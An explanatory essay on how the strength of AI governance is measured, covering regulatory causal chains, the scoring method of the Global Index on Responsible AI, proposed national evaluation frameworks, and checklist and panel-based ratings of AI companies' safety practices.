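# Measuring the strength of AI governance and estimating its effect on harm

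## What does it mean to measure the strength of AI governance?

AI governance consists of the laws, regulations, technical standards, official guidance and company policies that shape how organisations build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Research groups, international bodies and campaigning organisations now publish scores for it. Some scores rank countries by their AI laws and institutions, and others grade the companies that develop the largest AI systems.

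When people call a high-scoring country's AI governance "strong", they can mean quite different things. The government may have passed many AI laws, or it may have a well-funded regulator that inspects companies often. Companies may obey the rules, or AI may hurt fewer people. A country can do well on any one of these and badly on the others, so readers need to know which of them a score measures.

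### From rules to behaviour to outcomes

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania who works on how to evaluate regulation, distinguishes between activities, behaviours and outcomes. Activities are what the government does, such as writing rules, hiring staff, inspecting companies and fining them. Behaviours are what companies do in response. Outcomes are changes in the problem that prompted the rule, which for AI means changes in how much it harms people.

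In *Listening · Learning · Leading*, the Penn Program on Regulation's 2015 report on what makes a regulator excellent, Coglianese describes regulation as a causal chain. A regulator's budget, staff and legal powers affect what it does, its actions change how companies behave, and the companies' behaviour changes the world, often in several steps. In his example, cleaner air is an intermediate outcome that leads to the ultimate one, better public health, including fewer cases of asthma.

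In AI, for example, a law might require developers to test large models for dangerous abilities before release. The legislature's vote and the regulator's inspections would be activities. The behaviour would be developers running the tests and holding back a model that fails. An intermediate outcome might be fewer models on the market that can help a novice break into a computer network, and the ultimate outcome would be fewer break-ins.

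The chain can break at any point. For example, regulators may not enforce the laws that exist. The US Minerals Management Service was regulating offshore oil drilling when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010 and spilled oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Investigators found that unannounced inspections had fallen sharply before the accident and that the agency had not analysed critical safety data for a decade. Counting statutes and agencies in 2009 would not have revealed these failures, because both were in place.

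Companies may also comply fully with a rule that misses the problem. Coglianese gives the example of requiring airline passengers to show identification at security. Would-be terrorists can easily get false documents, so the checks may do little for safety, although passengers feel safer. He classes that feeling as a "perceptual" outcome, separate from substantive ones. A disaster can also happen under a regulator that does everything well, because the companies ultimately control the risk.

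Most indices of AI governance measure only the first link, the rules and institutions. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, maps the countries that have published a national AI strategy. The report warns that the map shows "policy intent rather than actual progress", since the data cover what governments published but not how well they carried it out.

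One reason for stopping there is that laws and strategies are public documents, while information on how companies build and use AI systems is much harder to get. *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI*, a World Economic Forum article about country rankings, describes that information as scattered across private companies or never collected. Coglianese calls the temptation to measure what is easy to find the "lamppost problem", after the joke about the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where the light is.

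### Composite indices

Most of these scores are composite indices, which combine many indicators into a single score. An indicator is one measured item, such as whether a country's law requires impact assessments. The standard manual is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Its running example is the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight indicators, including patents per head, the spread of the internet, telephones and years of schooling.

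People build composite indicators because no single measurement captures a broad idea like technological achievement, and because most readers understand one ranking more easily than a table with forty columns. Rankings also attract press coverage, which draws politicians' attention. A 2006 review cited in the handbook found more than 160 composite indicators.

Statisticians have long argued about composite indices. Some think a summary number can capture something real and get policy makers to pay attention. Others would publish the indicators without combining them. They regard the choice of weights as arbitrary because nothing in the data shows whether a privacy law should count twice as much as a training programme for civil servants, or half as much. The handbook does not try to settle this. It recommends treating an index as a way to start a discussion, though most readers of a league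 table expect much more from it. The OECD, which publishes composites of its own, has since warned that they are easily and often misinterpreted because users cannot see how they were made.

*Global Competition Review*, a journal that covers competition law, already rates the world's competition authorities, giving each up to five stars. Its staff concede that "it is impossible to compare all authorities on an absolute scale", since budgets, staff numbers and cases closed have no common unit and can't sensibly be added up. They therefore combine the data with interviews and impressions to reach a judgement. They report that a lot of the result seems to depend on how much money the authority has. Coglianese thinks an overall rating is still possible if someone openly chooses the measures, the weights and the pass mark, but the rating then depends on who chooses them.

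### Mandated rules and voluntary commitments

AI governance includes both things that companies must do and things that they have promised to do. Mandated rules have legal force and are backed by penalties or some other enforcement. Jones and McLaughlin (2022) quote Coglianese's definition of regulation, which distinguishes it by "some threat of consequences". For example, California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of large AI models to disclose their safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties from developers that do not comply.

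A voluntary commitment is a promise that the law does not require a company to make or keep. In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made several such commitments at the White House. Among other things, they promised to have people inside and outside the company test their systems before release. A company that skipped the tests would have faced embarrassment but no specific penalty for breaking the commitment.

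A good deal of AI governance is partly binding and partly voluntary. The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. In July 2025, a few weeks before those duties took effect, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice to help companies meet them. A company that refuses to sign the code must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

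Guidance can also work because a law might follow. The American video-game industry set up its own age-rating board in 1994, while members of Congress were threatening to impose a rating system. No statute required the board, but it is hard to call it purely voluntary. Similarly, a company's public promise can stop being purely voluntary if a consumer-protection agency later decides that breaking such a promise counts as deceiving customers.

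These distinctions matter for scoring, because an indicator that only records whether a policy exists gives a statute and a pledge the same score. They matter just as much for judging effects, because companies that volunteer for a programme may already have intended to do what it requires. Their good record would then be no evidence that the programme changed anything.

### What the existing indices measure

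*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) surveys most of the country-level indices before describing its own. The table groups the main ones by what they measure and adds two that grade companies.

| What it measures | Index | What goes into the score |
|---|---|---|
| AI capacity or readiness | Tortoise Global AI Index | A country's AI implementation, innovation and investment |
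| AI capacity or readiness | Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index | How ready a government is to use AI in public services |
| AI capacity or readiness | IMF AI Preparedness Index | Digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation, economic integration and regulation |
| Policy adoption | OECD.AI Index | Progress in carrying out the OECD's recommendation on AI |
| Policy adoption | AGILE Index | 43 legal, institutional and societal indicators for more than 40 countries |
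| Rights-based governance | Global Index on Responsible AI | AI policies, civil society's involvement and background conditions, from a human-rights perspective |
| Company practice | Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index | The safety practices of leading AI developers |
| Company practice | Foundation Model Transparency Index | How much developers disclose about their large general-purpose models |

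The readiness indices are the easiest to misread. A country can climb the Tortoise ranking by building data centres and training engineers, without protecting anyone from harm. The IMF's index includes regulation as one of several areas, but it measures how well prepared a country is to adopt AI.

The two policy indices come closer to measuring governance. A consortium of Chinese research institutions produces the AGILE Index (AI Governance International Evaluation), which sorts countries into four profiles, from "all-round leaders" to "foundation seekers", and gives some weight to whether a state can carry out its own rules. The World Economic Forum article reports a gap of more than 40 percentage points between high-income and middle-income countries in their capacity to implement regulation, and describes some countries as having strong strategy documents but weak enforcement.

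Adeleke and colleagues use 38 indicators, a fair number of which have little to do with AI rules. Their "enabling conditions" include the rule of law, the gender gap in mobile internet use and the share of energy from low-carbon sources. There is a case for including them, since a right to compensation is hard to enforce without working courts, but a country with good courts then scores points even if it has passed no AI laws. More unusually, the index also penalizes governments that themselves deploy AI systems of "unacceptable risk", which measures their conduct as users of AI.

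The two company indices measure behaviour more directly, though they depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is meant to measure disclosure, so a developer could in principle score well by fully describing poor safety work.

### What would have happened otherwise

Even a perfect measure of the rules would not show whether they helped. Suppose that criminals with cloned voices defraud 1,000 people in a country in one year. The government then requires companies that sell voice-cloning software to check that the speaker has consented, and the next year there are 700 victims. The rule's effect is the difference between 700 and the number of victims there would have been that year without it. If banks had also started to phone customers back before large transfers, and that alone would have reduced the number to 750, the rule prevented 50 frauds.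 If voice cloning was spreading so fast that there would otherwise have been 1,500 victims, the rule prevented 800.

The counterfactual is the number of victims there would have been without the rule, either 750 or 1,500 in this example. Nobody can observe it, so we have to estimate it to know what a rule did. A rise in harm does not prove that a rule failed. For example, if the number of victims rose to 1,200 in the second year, the rule would still have spared 300 people if there would have been 1,500 without it.

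The effects of real AI rules are harder to separate because the rules arrive close together. According to Stanford HAI's chronology, the EU released its code on 10 July 2025, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August, and California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September. By then, several large developers had been publishing safety frameworks for a year or more. If a company improved its framework that autumn, it could have done so because of the EU rules, the California law, its customers or a plan it already had.

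Measuring every link in the chain does not by itself show whether a policy caused an improvement. The OECD has proposed a scheme for judging how well countries make regulation, with separate measures for inputs, processes, outputs and outcomes. *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (The Regulatory Review, 2014) explains that the scheme supplies the information a causal study needs but does not establish causation, which requires a comparison. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommends in *Learning from Regulatory Experience* that agencies look for variation, comparing places, periods or groups of companies that have the rule with others that don't.

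Malcolm Sparrow, a scholar of regulation quoted in Coglianese's *Defining and Assessing Regulatory Excellence* (2015), wrote that agencies "should not feel obligated to prove causality". If the problem has shrunk, an agency can reasonably declare success and spend its money on the next one. Coglianese accepts that nobody can run a causal study of everything, and thinks the practical question is which measures deserve one. Sparrow's position seems fair for an agency managing its own workload. It is much less useful to a second government deciding whether to copy the rule, and international rankings exist largely to encourage such copying. In an essay for The Regulatory Review, Coglianese observed that governments routinely analyse rules before adopting them but pay remarkably little attention to what the rules do afterwards.

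The claim that strong AI governance makes people safer raises two questions, whether the scores measure governance and whether governance reduces harm. The answers can differ. An index could correctly rank countries by the strictness of their AI laws even if none of those laws prevented any injuries, and an inexpensive rule about voice cloning could save hundreds of people from fraud in a country near the bottom of the ranking.

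## How is a country's AI governance turned into a score?

The Global Index on Responsible AI, run by the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, publishes its whole method, so anyone can follow the calculation of a country's score from the documents to the final number. Adeleke and colleagues set out the formulas, and *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 135 countries and territories, with Norway ranked first.

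A network of more than 160 researchers, reviewers and partner organisations first looked for public evidence of what each government had done between 1 November 2023 and 30 September 2025. They read the evidence in its original languages and answered a questionnaire of up to 382 questions. Reviewers could send answers back for correction. The network found 376 "frameworks", the index's word for any law, policy, strategy or guideline, and 828 government initiatives.

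Of the index's 38 indicators, 23 use the answers and 15 use existing statistics. One of the 23 is a penalty applied at the end. The remaining 37 indicators are arranged in a grid of five policy areas, called dimensions, and three kinds of evidence, called pillars.

| Dimension | AI policy | Civil society | Enabling conditions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion and diversity | 3 | 1 | 3 | Children's rights, affordable devices |
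| Ethics and sustainability | 4 | 1 | 2 | Human oversight, rule of law |
| Labour and skills | 3 | 1 | 2 | Labour protections, AI literacy |
| Trust and safety | 4 | 1 | 5 | Impact assessments, cybersecurity |
| AI use in public service | 3 | 1 | 3 | Public procurement, access to public information |
| Total | 17 | 5 | 15 | |

### Scoring one indicator

A country can earn up to 22 points on each of the 17 AI policy indicators, with up to 16 for its frameworks and up to 6 for its initiatives.

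Most of the framework points depend on the type of document. A binding law gets 12 points and a non-binding law gets 11. Policies, strategies and white papers get between 10 and 12, and binding force again adds one point. A guideline gets 7, a draft gets 1, and a country with no framework gets 0.

Four further features are worth up to one point each:

- whether the framework applies across sectors or only in one;
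- whether the government consulted outside groups while writing it;
- whether it provides for its own operation, which for a law means a responsible body and arrangements for monitoring;
- how many of the indicator's three or four themes it covers, with half credit for partial coverage.

Researchers do not record consultation or operation for guidelines and drafts, so those documents cannot earn the two points.

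An initiative is a programme, project, institution or activity that the government runs, funds or orders. Each one earns two points, up to a maximum of three initiatives. The sum then goes onto a scale of 0 to 100:

Indicator score = (framework points + initiative points) ÷ 22 × 100

Suppose three countries have the same requirements for impact assessments, one in a binding law, one in a non-binding law and one in a guideline. Each text applies to both government and companies in every sector and covers three of the four themes. Each government also runs two related programmes.

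| | Binding law | Non-binding law | Guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of document | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| Applies across sectors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Consultation | 1 | 1 | not recorded |
| Operation | 1 | 1 | not recorded |
| Themes covered | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Two initiatives | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total out of 22 | 19.75 | 18.75 | 12.75 |
| Score out of 100 | 89.8 | 85.2 | 58.0 |

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has almost no binding force. It lets the government request information, issue guidance and publicly disclose non-compliance, but it sets no fines or criminal penalties for companies.

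Several other rules change the score more than binding force does. If a framework exempts defence and security, researchers multiply its points by 0.9. That exemption lowers the binding law in the example to 82.6, below the non-binding law without the exemption. If a country has only one framework on a topic and it covers only companies or only the state, they halve the framework's points. The binding law would then score 54.0, less than the guideline.

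Researchers can record up to two frameworks per indicator, and they average the two frameworks' points because they assume the frameworks complement each other. So if the country with the binding law also published the guideline, and researchers recorded both, its score would fall from 89.8 to 73.9, even though extra guidance on how to follow a law hardly weakens a country's governance.

### From indicators to a country's score

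The 15 enabling conditions come from datasets that other organisations had already compiled, such as the World Bank's measure of the rule of law. To put them on the common scale, Adeleke and colleagues compare countries with one another:

Score = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value) × 100

On each enabling condition, the best-placed country gets 100 and the worst gets 0. The Global Peace Index result is subtracted from 100 because a high value on that index is bad. A country can therefore lose points on an enabling condition just because the leader improved. This cannot happen on the policy indicators, because their maximum is always 22.

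To score civil society, researchers list up to six projects by non-governmental groups in each of the first four dimensions and calculate the share of the dimension's topics that each project addresses. They average these shares and reduce the average if there are fewer than four projects, so a country with one project keeps a quarter of it. In the public-service dimension, they instead check whether the government gives such groups a way to take part in AI policy.

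Within each dimension they average the indicators in each pillar and combine the three pillars with weights of 60%, 10% and 30%. The country's score is the plain average of the five dimensions, which comes to the same thing as:

Country score = 0.6 × AI policy + 0.1 × civil society + 0.3 × enabling conditions

A country with 70 for AI policy, 40 for civil society and 60 for enabling conditions gets 42 + 4 + 18, or 64.

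The weights originated in an exercise for the first edition, published in 2024, in which members of the core team each divided 100 points among the pillars. Government frameworks and actions got 80 points. The team still treats government policy as most important but now gives 30% of the weight to enabling conditions, which previously only adjusted the other scores. Civil society gets 10%, partly because the data on it are patchier. A country that led the world on every enabling condition but had no AI policy or civil society activity would score 30, which is above the average of 27 for the Global South (the developing economies, in this index).

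The last step is the penalty. Researchers look for credible evidence that the government itself has used AI in ways the index classes as an unacceptable risk:

- biometric surveillance;
- misuse in policing and criminal justice;
- social scoring;
- AI-driven cyberattacks;
- disinformation or influence operations;
- AI weapons or the use of AI in armed conflict;
- public services that discriminate.

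They record at most one case of each. One case cuts the country's score by 4%, two by 7%, three by 9% and four or more by 10%. The country that scored 64 would drop to 61.4 after one case and 57.6 after four.

The researchers found such cases in 35 countries, including Belarus and Myanmar but also Australia, Canada and Germany. The penalty depends on how many categories a government falls into, not on how many people it harmed. A government is also penalized only if someone has exposed the practice, which is more likely in a country with a free press. Adams and colleagues acknowledge both problems and concede that a government that commits serious violations may still score relatively well.

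### How much legal force counts

In the impact-assessment example, binding force was worth one point out of 22, or 4.5 on the scale of 0 to 100. If a country made its frameworks binding for all 17 policy indicators and changed nothing else, its AI policy pillar would rise by 4.5 and its overall score by 2.7. The country with a score of 64 loses about the same amount for a single documented case of unacceptable use.

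Any initiative is worth two points on an indicator, so a training workshop can earn twice as much as binding force does. The non-binding law with one workshop would score 76.1, while the binding law with no initiatives would score 71.6. The formula also treats all initiatives alike, so a workshop counts as much as an independent oversight body.

The index scores laws well above guidelines. A country with guidelines like the one in the example on all 17 indicators would score about 19 points lower overall than a country with the binding laws. The score hardly depends on whether anyone can be penalised for breaking the rule. None of the framework points depends on the size of the fines or on whether a regulator has ever imposed one.

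The scarcity of binding rules is one of the main complaints in the index's own report, but whether rules are binding has little effect on a country's score. When a framework covered a topic, it was non-binding in 78% of cases in the Global South and 42% in the Global North. Northern countries had frameworks on 11.1 topics on average and southern countries on 4.7, so a typical northern country has binding rules on about six topics and a typical southern country on about one. Binding force adds roughly 0.16 points per topic to the final score, so the whole difference in legal force explains about one point of the gap between the regions' average scores, which are 55 and 27.

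The rankings also show that a country can score well without a general AI law. The United Kingdom has none and relies largely on existing regulators and non-statutory principles, yet it ranks seventh (the index's own robustness audit gives a range of sixth to eleventh), ahead of Spain, Belgium and Poland, where the EU's AI Act applies directly. Brazil, whose general AI bill has been before its legislature for more than three years, ranks eleventh. The UK and Brazil both have binding rules in particular sectors, so their ranks don't clearly show how a country without binding rules would score.

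Giving legal force a small weight is defensible. A vague statute with no staff to enforce it may do less than detailed guidance that companies follow, and the first edition's own makers criticized it for looking at little beyond whether a framework existed and how enforceable it was. But a reader can't tell from the score where companies face legal duties.

### Recording legal force separately

Two studies from August 2026 handle the problem by treating what a rule requires and whether it binds as different questions.

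In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) propose a way to score a whole portfolio of official documents, including laws, strategies, budgets and guidance. They designed it around seven countries (China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US) and the EU. The evaluator must list every document and fix a cutoff date before scoring, which prevents anyone from adding a flattering document after seeing a poor result. The date also matters because policies change quickly. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was for a time the main part of American AI policy, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025.

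The framework has 25 criteria in five categories, and each criterion divides into narrower questions. The evaluator answers each question with a score from 1 to 5, using written descriptions called anchors:

1. The search found no relevant provision.
2. The documents acknowledge the issue but commit nobody to anything specific.
3. There is a concrete provision with important gaps.
4. A clear provision covers the main points.
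5. The provision is detailed and names who must do what.

The evaluator cites the passage that supports each score. The scores only rank the answers, so the step from 1 to 2 need not be as large as the step from 4 to 5.

Question 8.4 covers only legal status. Judged on their main AI instruments alone, the EU and South Korea would each get a 5, because their AI acts are binding legislation. Singapore would get a 2, because its Model AI Governance Framework is non-binding official guidance. Singapore can still score well on other questions for describing a practice in detail.

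If the evaluator cannot tell whether a provision exists, perhaps because the document is unavailable in a language they can read reliably, they mark the question "not scorable" and leave it out of the average. For example, if a criterion has three questions, with scores of 4 and 3 and one marked "not scorable", its average is 3.5. Treating the third provision as absent would lower the average to 2.7. The Global Index on Responsible AI has no such category for its policy indicators, so a framework that its researchers failed to find gets no credit.

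Legal status barely affects the total here either. It is one of at least four questions under enforceability, which is one of six criteria in a category worth 20%. With the default equal weights, it makes up at most 1/120 of the overall score, so the gap between Singapore's 2 and the EU's 5 changes the total by at most 0.025 on the five-point scale. The advantage is that readers can still see the 5 and the 2 below the total, and Prabhakar and colleagues advise starting with the category results.

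The separation is also incomplete, because some of the other anchors depend on whether a practice is compulsory. For independent audits, a score of 2 means the policy encourages audits without mandating them, and every higher score requires a mandate. A country that relies on voluntary guidance therefore loses points for this several times, however good the guidance is.

The framework is still a proposal, and nobody has used it to score a complete portfolio. It is not known whether two evaluators reading the same documents would agree. Under the proposal, evaluators would score independently and publish how closely they agreed before discussing their differences.

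Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including France, Japan, Kenya and Peru, that are home to no developer of the most advanced AI models. They read the official texts for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They found 382 provisions in 101 documents and classified each by its wording, but did not produce a score.

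| Wording | Provisions |
|---|---|
| Recommendations ("should") | 181 |
| Requirements ("must") | 94 |
| Prohibitions ("shall not") | 64 |
| Standing mandates for public bodies | 27 |
| Duties to report | 9 |
| Permissions ("may") | 7 |

Separately, they recorded whether each document was binding law. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and most of the 94 "must" requirements were outside it. A ministry can write "must" in a guideline that no court would enforce, so counting strongly worded provisions can exaggerate how much is legally compulsory.

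A mapping based on documents can also understate governance, as in Japan. Schwab and colleagues found no binding Japanese law on general-purpose AI, but the government's 2026 procurement guideline is written in mandatory terms, and suppliers have to meet it to win contracts. A Japanese expert told them that recipients of ministry guidance take it to mean "obey". Similarly, a bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance on AI can expect to be questioned about it, even if the guidance creates no legal duty. An expert on Chile said that industry at first resisted a recommendation from the consumer agency, but chatbots on Chilean commercial websites now identify themselves as AI. These are the accounts of individual experts, and the mapping itself covers only what the documents require.

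Schwab and colleagues also recorded what powers public bodies have. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. In the Global Index on Responsible AI, setting up such a body could count as an initiative and earn the country two points, whatever the body's powers.

The two projects can give very different impressions of the same country. Chile ranks 14th of 135 countries in the index, but the twenty-jurisdiction mapping lists only one relevant document for it, a bill that the legislature has not passed. Much of the difference arises because the index also covers procurement, skills and children's rights, among other areas, and gives credit for courts and civil society. Both results can be correct, but it would be wrong to infer from Chile's rank that it regulates the most powerful AI models.

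### Commitments and their implementation

Adams and colleagues found some form of commitment to responsible AI in 128 of the 135 countries, but the average score was only about 35 out of 100. They attribute the low average mainly to a gap between adopting frameworks and implementing them. Where a country had an active framework on a topic, they found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases overall and 45% in the Global South.

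For this purpose a framework counts as implemented if researchers found at least one related government initiative. That is a low bar. Training courses and workshops were the most common activity, and 70 countries had run them to implement a framework. Far fewer had built anything lasting:

- 28 countries had an independent oversight body;
- 23 had a system of standards or certification;
- 22 had a system for monitoring and evaluation;
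- 16 had an advisory process that brought in several groups.

The 55% would probably be much lower if workshops did not count. But some governments do things they never publish, and the researchers would have missed those.

Governments have been much more willing to teach people about AI than to restrict it. AI literacy was among the strongest areas, with some activity in 106 countries. Frameworks on retraining workers exist in 72 countries, but only 39 have one on protecting workers' rights. A framework on children's rights exists in 55 countries, and the researchers found evidence of implementation in 27 of them. Governments were weakest on their own use of AI, with only 18% of countries requiring public bodies to disclose the algorithmic systems they use.

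The report's two forewords emphasize different reasons why the South lags. Robert Opp, chief digital officer of the United Nations Development Programme, lists weak bargaining power alongside shortages of money, infrastructure and technical capacity. Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, thinks the problem is weak bargaining power rather than a lack of capacity, because these countries have to regulate technology that they depend on and cannot yet replace. More funding for regulators would ease the shortages Opp lists, but would do less if governments are holding back for fear of losing investment. The index can't show which explanation is right, because it records which measures exist but not why.

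Binding rules have spread since the first edition, though less widely than the totals suggest. Adams and colleagues counted 76 cases in which a country gained an enforceable framework on a topic, 67 of them in the Global North. The EU's AI Act accounts for 51 of the 76, because researchers credited it to each of the 21 member states in the index on several topics. When the researchers stopped collecting evidence in September 2025, the Act's prohibitions and its rules for general-purpose models applied, but most of the duties for high-risk systems, such as human oversight, did not. The EU has since revised the timetable for several of those duties.

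The index cannot show whether a country's governance has improved overall since 2024, because its makers changed the indicators and formulas between editions. They warn that a change in a country's score may reflect the new method, and they compare the editions only on simpler facts, such as whether a framework exists and whether it is binding. Nobody can therefore use the two sets of overall scores to check whether harm from AI fell in the countries whose governance improved most.

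Adams and colleagues make little use of the scores in presenting their findings. They think it is clearer to write that 55 countries have a framework on children's rights than that the average score on children's rights is 28, and they note that a score depends on choices readers may not be able to see. Some statisticians make much the same argument for publishing indicators without combining them.

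Adeleke and colleagues state that the index "does not directly assess the effectiveness of these measures in achieving their intended objectives". A government that trains 500 officials to spot discriminatory software earns its two points even if they never find any. The index also does not measure how AI systems affect people's rights or how AI companies behave.

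## How are AI companies' safety practices scored?

One score for AI companies' safety practices is a checklist of yes-or-no questions about promises that companies made to the White House. Another averages letter grades from a panel of experts.

### A checklist of promises

After the first seven companies signed the White House commitments, eight more signed in September 2023 and Apple signed in July 2024. Researchers later scored how well each of the 16 had kept them. The eight commitments fill three pages with general language, so the researchers first split them into 30 indicators. For example, the commitment on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) became three questions: whether the company does it internally, whether it brings in outside experts, and whether the testing covers every risk the commitment lists.

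Each question had its own test. To count as sharing information with government, a company had to pass on non-public information through a lasting arrangement, so testifying to the Senate was not enough. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws, did not count as outside red-teaming.

Two researchers then independently answered all 30 questions for all 16 companies and gave a public source for each answer. They looked at each company's main model at the end of 2024, such as OpenAI's o1. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers call this substantial agreement, but two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. They attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments. "Protecting children", for instance, could mean blocking abusive images or watching how young children use chatbots.

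A company's score is the percentage of the 30 questions answered yes. The average was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, at 13% (four out of 30), though it had signed only five months before the end of 2024. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%. This difference does not show that signing changed any company's behaviour.

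| Commitment | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% |

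The top and bottom rows depend on the scoring of questions that did not apply. Half of the companies had no models that produce audio or images, and they received the full score for marking such content. The other half averaged 84%.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The researchers' headline average score for protecting weights is 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero, but their detailed table gives an average of 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company. The table gives Palantir three yeses by default because it does not develop frontier models (the most advanced ones), but the headline average is correct only if those three answers are counted as no.

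Palantir's overall score in the same table is 47%, and seven of its 14 yes answers are defaults of this kind. Without those seven questions, it would have scored 7 out of 23, or 30%. The "not scorable" option that Prabhakar and colleagues use for country policies would avoid this problem.

### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2026) relies much more on judgement. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered.

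Seven reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise. The indicators have no point values, so reviewers decide how much weight to give each one. A reviewer could, for example, give testing for dangerous abilities more weight than bug bounties. The institute asks reviewers to grade against absolute standards, so in principle every company could get an A.

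The institute converts the letter grades into numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the six domain scores with equal weight.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
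| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

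A company gets the highest letter whose threshold it reaches. OpenAI was 0.02 short of a C+, and xAI missed a passing grade by 0.05. The industry scores lowest on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Reviewers found that even the top three companies had no explicit strategy for this, and gave them better marks than the others mostly for their research and their support for outside researchers.

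A panel can take account of contradictions that a checklist ignores. Meta's written policy on whistleblowers looked reasonable, but reviewers marked the company down because it had enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. On the White House checklist, Meta received a yes for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations. The researchers noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child abuse, but they had decided to credit good steps even when a company also did something that undermined them.

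The checklist is much easier to verify than the institute's grades. The researchers published the reason for each of the 480 answers, so Adobe can see why it got a no for internal red-teaming and dispute it. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the panel disagreed. Reviewers clearly disagreed at times, as when some saw "not much to evaluate" in the whistleblowing record of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation at those companies.

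### The weakened promises to pause

Five of the nine companies have published a safety framework, a document describing the dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Some earlier versions included a promise to stop development if a model came close to a danger threshold, whatever competitors were doing. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped such promises.

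Anthropic replaced its promise to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending partly on its competitors. Its current policy also lets it justify going ahead partly by comparing its models' abilities and safeguards with those of competitors. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision if that comparison plays a major role in it.

OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards in response to the risk that other developers' models already pose. It can do this only if the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, it publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developers'. Reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks and that Meta had also retreated.

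One argument for these changes is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, provided that other well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, verifiably stopped at the same time. But neither has defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Reviewers also worried that if every company's promise depends on what the others do, standards could fall across the industry without anyone breaking a promise. Their account of the incentive seems right to me, whether or not companies should pause alone.

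### Comparing one year with the next

Anthropic scored 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* in July 2025 and 2.66 in July 2026. Although its overall score barely changed, its grades rose from C to B- on safety frameworks and from D to D+ on existential safety, and fell from A- to B on governance and from A- to B+ on information sharing.

A difference of 0.02 is also small enough to come from replacing one reviewer. If four reviewers grade a domain and a new one gives a B+ where their predecessor gave a B-, the company's overall score rises by 0.025.

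The institute also changed the indicators. It kept 31 of the 2025 edition's 33 in some form, dropped two tests of how well models resist attack, and added six indicators, including military use and whether the company has signed the EU's Code of Practice. It moved lobbying from governance to information sharing. A company that did the same things in both years could therefore get different grades.

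The panel also changed. Four of the six reviewers from 2025 served again in 2026, alongside three who had not graded the 2025 edition. Because individual grades are confidential, nobody outside the institute can check whether those four became stricter or more lenient.

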